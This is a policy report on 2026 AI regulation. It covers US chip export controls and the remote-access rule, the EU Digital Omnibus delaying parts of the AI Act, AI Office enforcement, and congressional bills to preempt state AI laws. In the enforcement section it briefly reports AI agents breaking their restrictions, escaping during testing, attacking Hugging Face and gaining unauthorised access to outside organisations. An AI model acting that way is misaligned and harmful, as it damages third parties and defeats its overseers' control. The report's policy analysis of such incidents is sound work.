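The Commerce Department has since licensed the sale of nearly 880,000 chips. If all of them were H200s, their combined computing power would be almost nine times the level at which Executive Order 14110 required a cluster's owner to report it. A licence only permits a sale, so the number delivered may be lower, and the chips would be divided among many buyers.

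BIS did this without removing the H200 from the list of controlled chips. Companies still need a licence, but officials now grant many that they would previously have refused. A later administration could just as easily go back to refusing them, but it could not retrieve the chips already in China.

The US government has also used export controls as a bargaining tool. In 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that less than two months later, during trade talks with China, the bureau suspended this Affiliates Rule until 10 November 2026. A government that requires licences for chip exports to gain an advantage over a rival can relax the requirement when it wants something else from that rival. The same officials would face this temptation under a halt.

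### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when it was published three days later. The new rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, which BIS wrote "has never been enforced". According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the release followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy. His departure increased concern that Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's best chips in Southeast Asia. BIS attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this attribution as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

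Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", also appears in American export documents from autumn 2026 and can mislead readers. BIS describes the new rule as covering "super intelligence (SI) chips", the same processors it used to call AI chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a definition under which software that recommends products to online shoppers is an "SI tool". The firm also applies the new term to the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, although BIS wrote "artificial intelligence" in 2025. The remote-access rule does not specifically concern superintelligence in the sense used in the debate over a halt.

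The main change is that an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the data centre rents or will rent more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to Chinese-owned customers. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips in a group. The rule also applies to customers from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

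At 16,000 TPP a chip, 12 million TPP equals 750 H100s, the same number that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance was more than twice as high. But that allowance was the number of chips a buyer outside China could import in a year, while the new threshold is the amount of computing power a data centre can provide to Chinese-owned customers before its suppliers need a licence.

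At full speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so the rule should stop Chinese companies from renting enough chips in one place for frontier training without a licence. The same chips could reach 10^24, the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training, in about 15 days. BIS also treats "linked data centres" that share work as a single system when it counts chips, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between buildings. A customer could still rent fewer chips from each of several unconnected companies and train a separate model on each set.

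Exporters must check a data centre's customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The checks go beyond the direct customer, because the control also covers a non-Chinese company that rents chips to train models for a Chinese one. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

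The duties continue after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner of chips already installed abroad must get permission before starting to provide Chinese-owned customers with computing power above the threshold. A data centre already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. A halt would also need some control over installed chips, and the new rule gives officials a limited form of that control. But BIS mostly asks who the customers are, and it sets no limit on what American or allied companies may train on the same machines.

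Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are especially likely to reach prohibited users. The five additions raise the number of countries with a licence requirement from about 40 to about 45, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American-owned recipients in the five countries are exempt if their suppliers send BIS a monthly report of the buyer, product, quantity and TPP. These reports will give the government a partial count of chips abroad. BIS had eased its treatment of the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. Most shipments there still need a licence, with a presumption of approval.

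| Subject | Diffusion Rule, as published in January 2025 | Rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where chips need a licence | All, with exemptions for 18 allies | About 45 |
| Limits on quantity | Caps for about 120 countries | No country caps; H200 sales to China limited to half of US sales |
| Small orders | About 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer without a licence | Special allowance removed |
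| Trusted data centres | Approval in return for security measures | Programme removed; a general one for trusted buyers remains |
| Chips rented to Chinese-owned companies | Checks on some training of controlled models | Licence above about 750 H100s |
| Model weights | Licence for closed models above 10^26 operations | No specific control |

BIS kept the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to advanced chips that factories abroad make with US technology, even after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign server. A halt that relied on chip licensing would need this rule to cover TSMC.

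Nothing replaced the control on model weights, the only part of the Diffusion Rule that applied to a model because of the computation used to train it. The government did use general export law against one model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Otherwise, BIS kept or strengthened the controls that target China and dropped those that would have applied to most of the world. The broader controls matter more for a halt, because a developer in any country could break it.

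### Whether export law covers rented computing power

The new rule may go beyond what Congress has authorised. The Export Control Reform Act lets the government control the export and re-export of items, and their transfer within a foreign country. A company that rents a data centre's chips over the internet receives no item. WilmerHale recalls that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider does not ship anything to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it the power to control remote access, which seems unnecessary if it already had that power.

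BIS responds by regulating the hardware. Requiring a licence for a new shipment to a data centre with Chinese-owned customers looks like an ordinary export control, since the exporter sends a physical chip abroad and knows how it will be used. For chips already abroad, BIS argues that a change to a prohibited use counts as a "transfer" within the country, and its regulations have long defined transfers to include a change of use. This argument is weaker, because the chips stay in place under the same owner and only the tenant changes. WilmerHale also notes that BIS requires existing data centres to obtain a licence within 90 days but does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift.

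BIS also claims that the 2023 control always covered data centres where a Chinese-owned company had remote use of more than half of the computing power. It wants companies that read the control more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable.

A company could challenge the rule in court, but the limits on judicial review would make a case harder to bring. If BIS is right, a president seeking a halt can use existing law to restrict what foreign data centres do with American chips, and most of the world's advanced AI chips are American designs. Otherwise, he needs new authority from Congress. Neither outcome would give him authority over clusters in the United States, where no export takes place.

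Congress could settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act. The House has passed such a bill, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it has not become law. Supporters of chip controls have also tried to attach them to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. In 2025 the Senate's version of the bill for fiscal 2026 included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but Congress dropped it from the final law. Chip provisions in the fiscal 2027 bill would also have to survive negotiations between the House and Senate. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

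## Postponing a statute: the EU Digital Omnibus and the AI Act

Parliament and the Council had to agree to any change to the AI Act, so the European Commission could not drop it with a press release, as the US Commerce Department did with the Diffusion Rule. In 2026, Parliament and the Council voted for the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before those rules were due to start.

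Most of the Act regulates AI according to its use, not the power of the underlying model. A system is "high-risk" if it serves a listed purpose, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or assessing borrowers, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for those with "systemic risk", mainly models above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems but none of the duties on general-purpose models, which are the ones that matter for a halt.

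### The original timetable

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* sets out the stages in which the AI Act's duties were to begin. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Makers of products containing high-risk AI had until August 2027.

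The duties for high-risk systems needed the most preparation. A provider must manage a system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and show that the system complies before selling it. The Act describes these requirements in general terms, and the EU expected two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. Authorities presume that a company that follows these standards complies with the Act. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the two bodies were still working on them in September 2026, according to *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026).

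### Eight months from proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, the duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or twelve months for products. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would have begun in December 2027, or August 2028 for products.

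Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators expected a deal with the Council in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they disagreed about products already covered by other EU safety laws. They reached a deal in May. Both sides were in a hurry because the high-risk duties would otherwise have started in August, with few standards or national authorities in place. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. EU laws usually take effect twenty days after publication, which would have been too late, so the legislators cut the period to three days. The AI Act itself had taken more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

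Parliament and the Council replaced the Commission's conditional dates with fixed ones and chose the latest dates the Commission had proposed. Companies can now plan with more confidence, but the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are ready.

The two institutions also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems built for that purpose and systems that can easily produce such material because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The ban began on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Legislators who reopen a law can therefore tighten and relax it in the same text.

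### What moved, and by how much

| Group of duties | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans on harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
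| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| National test environments ("sandboxes") for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | New rule |

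The European Union's Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), permanently weakened a few duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough; they only have to support their learning. The regulation moves machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where other product laws protect people well enough that the Act's own requirements can be limited.

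The delay also enlarged an exemption for existing systems. Article 111 applies the high-risk duties to a system already on the market at a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Omnibus moved the cut-off from 2 August 2026 to the new start dates for the duties, so a company can sell a CV-screening program for the first time in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements. For AI in products, the cut-off moved by two years, while the duties moved by only one.

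The exemption covers each type and model of system, so if a company lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off, every later unit of the same design is exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, and the Act's bans apply to old and new systems alike. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned before the final vote that the delay and the exemption together could leave some of the most sensitive systems permanently outside the law. How many systems stay exempt will depend on what counts as a significant change. Companies update most software often, so many programs could lose their exemption within a few years, while a medical device may keep the same design for much longer.

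Providers that had put a general-purpose model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the AI Act, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Omnibus did not change that date.

An exemption like the one for high-risk systems would be dangerous in a halt. If a government announced a start date sixteen months ahead and exempted models that already existed, developers would have a strong incentive to train as much as they could before then. The cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier could complete more than a dozen training runs of 10^26 operations in that time, even at a third of its rated speed.

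### The frontier duties that kept their dates

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons among the systemic risks.

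The notification duty in Article 52 of the Act is especially useful for a halt. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the training-compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large runs in advance, the notice can arrive before training ends. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Executive Order 14110, and the duty was still in force in December 2026, nearly two years after the American reporting duty ended. But like the Commission's power to withdraw a model, it may not reach a developer who trains outside the EU and keeps the model in-house.

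These duties survived despite opposition from industry. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused to pause the rules for general-purpose models, and they took effect a month later. By the time it proposed the Omnibus, postponing them would have meant suspending duties that companies already had to obey.

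The Commission's reasons for the delay also did not apply to the frontier rules. The high-risk rules rely on authorities in 27 countries, and many of those authorities did not exist yet, but the Commission's AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. Providers of those models do not have to wait for standards from CEN and CENELEC, because they can follow a Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025 and which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. The machinery exemption suggests another reason, that European manufacturers had more to gain from delaying the product rules than from delaying rules aimed mostly at American AI companies.

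The Omnibus weakened one tool for regulating frontier models. The Act had let the Commission approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have extended the Code to companies that refused to sign. Legislators removed that power, arguing that codes have limited legal effect and do not need formal approval. Meta, the best-known developer that has not signed the Code, must still comply with the Act but can choose another way to show that it complies.

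The Omnibus delayed the duties defined by use but kept the dates for those defined by a model's capability. This is good news for a halt, which would also have to identify models by capability or training compute. But the capability-based duties cover documentation, testing and reporting, and complying with them did not require any company to stop training a model, so opposition to a halt would be much stronger.

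### What the AI Office gained

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps. The office can first demand documents. If those are not enough, the office or independent experts can evaluate the model, with access to its source code. Finally, the office can use Article 93 to request that the company change or withdraw the model. The company can avoid this last step by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

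The Omnibus gave the AI Office added powers over finished AI products. The Office now has sole responsibility for systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that the developer of a general-purpose model, or another company in its group, builds on that model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep responsibility for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, banking and the courts.

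For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, seal its offices and order it to explain how a system works. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. These powers are broader than those any US agency has under a law written for AI, though OpenAI and Anthropic train their models and keep most of their staff in the United States. The office also can't use these powers against high-risk uses until December 2027, when the duties for those uses begin.

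Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires the office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, which has also set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, much like the one the Future of Life Institute had asked for in the United States.

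### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before it could fine them. Foo reported the talks on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Earlier that month, OpenAI agents had broken their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

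The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers and covered security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. All the large developers replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

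On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, told Portuguese journalists that the office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but she said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

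Virkkunen said that the Commission could open investigations next, but by early December it had not announced any investigation, fine or request to restrict a model. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her as saying that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She was describing the company's responsibility, although the Act gives the Commission its own power to act.

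The Commission may be slow without being weak. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. A halt would need faster enforcement, and the AI Office took nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face to ask detailed questions about it.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents were being tested when they escaped. If the exemption applies, the AI Office would have little authority during the period when a halt would need to take effect. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and the duty to manage systemic risk covers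 that whole life. On this reading, a developer that plans to sell a model in the EU must already control its risks during training. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It can do so only if the Act covers those models, so a court ruling on the exemption would decide how useful this power is to a halt.

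### The case for delay, and the objections

The legislators' main argument for the delay was that companies could not reasonably comply. Without standards, a company would have had to guess what the general requirements meant and risk a fine for guessing wrong. Many countries had also not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. On 2 August 2026, most member states were about to miss the deadline for naming them, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report.

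The missing standards are a weaker reason for the delay than they seem. Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary, since a company can show compliance in other ways. Caroli argues that the missing authorities were the bigger problem because the law cannot work without them. If so, the delay was necessary because the national governments that voted for it had been late to set up those authorities.

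Supporters also argued that European companies needed relief to compete with American and Chinese ones. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report on competitiveness that the EU's complex digital rules were holding back its companies. The high-risk rules also apply to foreign companies selling in the EU, but a large American company can spread the cost of complying over more sales than a small European firm that sells mainly at home.

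Critics replied that the delay rewarded companies that had not prepared. When the Commission proposed it, experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat from rules the EU had adopted only a year earlier, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Firms that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained little by doing so, and next time they may wait to see whether the date moves. Governments that are slow to appoint authorities might do the same.

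Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates do not depend on the standards. But the original dates did not depend on them either, and the EU has postponed fixed dates more than once. It delayed its law against imports linked to deforestation by a year in December 2024, shortly before the rules were due to apply, and did the same a year later. If the standards are still incomplete in late 2027, the argument for delay that worked in 2026 will apply again. Opponents of a halt might also seek a delay instead of a repeal, since a short delay sounds more reasonable and would still give developers time to train new models.

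Raposo objects that the Omnibus only postponed the Act's problems, which she thinks lie in the design of its rules. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. A single set of standards has to work for hospitals, police forces and schools, and Europe has too few bodies qualified to assess products under several laws at once. She therefore expects companies to be as uncertain in December 2027 as they were in 2026, and complicated rules to keep favouring companies with many lawyers. She does praise the ban on non-consensual sexual images, because it addresses a specific problem.

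The Omnibus did more than Raposo acknowledges. It simplified assessments and ordered guidance on how the Act fits with other product laws, though that guidance is not due until August 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties begin. Her criticism of the compute threshold is less convincing. She objects that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model has crossed 10^25 operations, but those developers are the ones the threshold is meant to cover.

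### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission also abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, and it needed no vote to do so because the directive had not become law. The directive, proposed in September 2022, was meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, since victims often cannot prove how an AI system caused their loss. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm.

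The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the Council, and it did so later that year. Some members of Parliament wanted to continue, but they could not revive the directive themselves because Parliament can ask the Commission for a new proposal but cannot introduce one.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, so the directive does not cover most of the losses a business might suffer from a hacking agent.

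## Bills in Congress to override state AI laws

Between May 2025 and December 2026, supporters of a single national rulebook tried five times to get a federal law overriding state AI laws, and none has succeeded. This matters for a halt because states such as California impose most of the binding duties that American frontier developers still have.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models or automated decisions for ten years. States could still have enforced general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The bill did not replace the state laws with federal rules. California adopted its frontier AI law that September, and under the House text the state could not have enforced it until 2035.

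Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but must deal with taxes and spending, so Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal money. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) explains that states enforcing AI rules would have lost funding. Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes preemption. Opponents still included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, moved to strike the provision, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

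That vote overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he had lost. By September he was saying the idea was "not at all dead".

Late that year, House Republican leaders tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence authorisation bill. They never agreed on a public text, so it is unclear exactly which laws it would have blocked. Butler noted at the time that the proposals overlapped and did not form a single standard. The attempt failed mainly because Republicans disagreed among themselves. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, quoted in Semafor's *Debatable*, wanted a national minimum that states could exceed, and cited Tennessee's protection of singers' voices as a legitimate state concern. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

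### From a White House outline to a three-year freeze

In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The blogger treeofwoe points out in *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* that Trump's AI policy needs legislation to outlast him. But the framework was an outline, and it could not override state laws until Congress turned it into a bill and passed it. EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

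Sen. Marsha Blackburn voted against the moratorium, but she supports national rules and has proposed her own. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the bill's full name includes the goal of eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos".

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named two California laws the draft would affect, one requiring developers to publish summaries of their training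 data and another on marking AI-generated content.

Its effect on frontier safety laws was less clear. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override the California or Illinois laws.

Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for its freeze on state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them.

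The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. So did the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that the industry would use the freeze in court to get other state measures struck down.

The draft also had a procedural problem because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan split it up, and the House Science Committee approved its share in July. The frontier safety rules became a separate bill with a different preemption clause.

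### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by adding most of the computation afterwards. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

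A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an outside audit every year. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation. State attorneys general could sue violators for up to $1 million a day, unless the federal government sued first. Because states could sue, an administration would find it harder to drop these duties by declining to enforce them, as the Commerce Department did with the Diffusion Rule.

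In return, section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes a model commits without human oversight, or a model evading control.

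Four savings clauses list what states could still do. They could apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, such as fraud laws. They could regulate the businesses and people who use AI, as long as their rules put no duties on developers for training or release. They could protect minors, for example by requiring parental controls. They could also set conditions for the AI their own governments buy. A large state might use its purchases to influence developers it could not regulate directly.

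The meaning of "new" could be disputed in court, because it might cover any duty beyond the federal ones or only duties that states adopt after the Act. California's law was already in force when Obernolte introduced the bill, so it might survive on the second reading. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the first reading, because it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The ban on enforcing state rules, as well as adopting them, also supports the first reading. But a summary is not part of the law, and a judge could give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "new".

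Section 9 would also override state law for more developers than the replacement duties would cover. It defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum amount of training compute. A state therefore could not require incident reports from a company that trains a model with 10^25 operations, even though the bill would not require them either.

States might also lose their rules before the federal ones begin. Section 9 has no start date of its own, while large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready, according to an endorsement carried by Capitol Releases. Section 9 also has no expiry date, unlike the freeze in the June draft.

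### An invented state law under both versions

On 19 November 2026 Trahan outlined a new version with "floor preemption", which would leave in force only state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and a state then adopts a safety law for large AI developers. The state law borrows from HB 286, a Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports but failed in 2026. The table applies both versions to five provisions. The results for the floor are less certain because Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November.

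| Provision of the invented law | July text | Floor version |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the state 30 days before a training run above 10^26 operations | Void, as a disclosure about training and catastrophic risk | Probably survives, since the federal bill has no such duty |
| Undergo an outside audit every two years | Void | Gives way to the annual federal audit |
| Report safety incidents with models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations | Void, although no federal duty replaces it | Probably survives |
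| Provide parental controls on chatbots | Survives, as a protection for minors | Survives, if Trahan keeps that clause |
| Suspend training when a state official finds a model dangerous | Unclear | Unclear, but with a better chance |

The first provision would be the most useful for a halt because it would restore at state level some of what the federal government lost when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. States could fill that gap under the floor but not under the July text.

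The last provision is harder to judge. Section 9(b) covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, and an order to stop training is none of these. If the state required developers to pass an audit before training, the provision would clearly be void, because the bill lists such approvals under auditing. An official's order based on the state's own evidence would be easier to defend. Developers would still argue that it interfered with the federal system for emergency orders, or that one state was trying to control business in other states. A floor would not remove those objections. Even a valid order might achieve little, since a developer could move the training to another state.

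A federal floor would also create work for the courts, which would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective". That is easy when the two laws differ only in how often they require audits. It is much harder when the state's audits are less frequent but more thorough.

### Whether any of the bills could stop a model

The moratorium would not have created a power to stop training or release, and it would have made any state law with that power unenforceable. The defence bill produced no agreed text on overriding state laws, and the White House asked for light regulation. The frontier rules in the June draft consisted of transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

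Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Verification organisations would have to refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. If the danger were too urgent for a warning, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without one, which would bind the developer on delivery. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds.

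A company that ignored an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke it could go to prison for ten years. The order would cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so it would be difficult to evade by releasing the same system under another name.

But section 8 would be a poor basis for a general halt. The Secretary would have to name the developer and the model in each order and show that the danger was present or impending. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the Secretary needs a new finding based on the current facts. To stop one model for ten years, the Secretary would have to issue a final order and renew it about forty times. The Secretary would also have to lift the order once the danger had passed. The Secretary could also decline to issue an order at all.

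The definitions create another gap. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so on a strict reading the Secretary could not stop a first training run until it had passed that level. A halt would need to prevent such runs from starting. The power may have been meant to apply earlier, since the bill includes developers that have only begun training, but a developer could dispute that reading in court.

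The most important limit for a halt is in section 8(l), which makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it referred to section 8. The government used general export law against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but under this bill it could not use that law again because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still act for another reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign government. The bill would create the first express federal power to stop a training run, but it would also prevent officials from using older and possibly broader powers to address these risks.

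### One national standard or fifty

Technology companies argue that different rules in every state cost them money and slow the adoption of AI. OpenAI made a version of this argument in March 2025, when it proposed to the White House that developers who voluntarily cooperate with the federal government get relief from state AI rules.

The largest figure comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. In November 2025 he estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also predates the FRONTIER Act, so it is of little use for judging the value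 of overriding state rules in only three areas.

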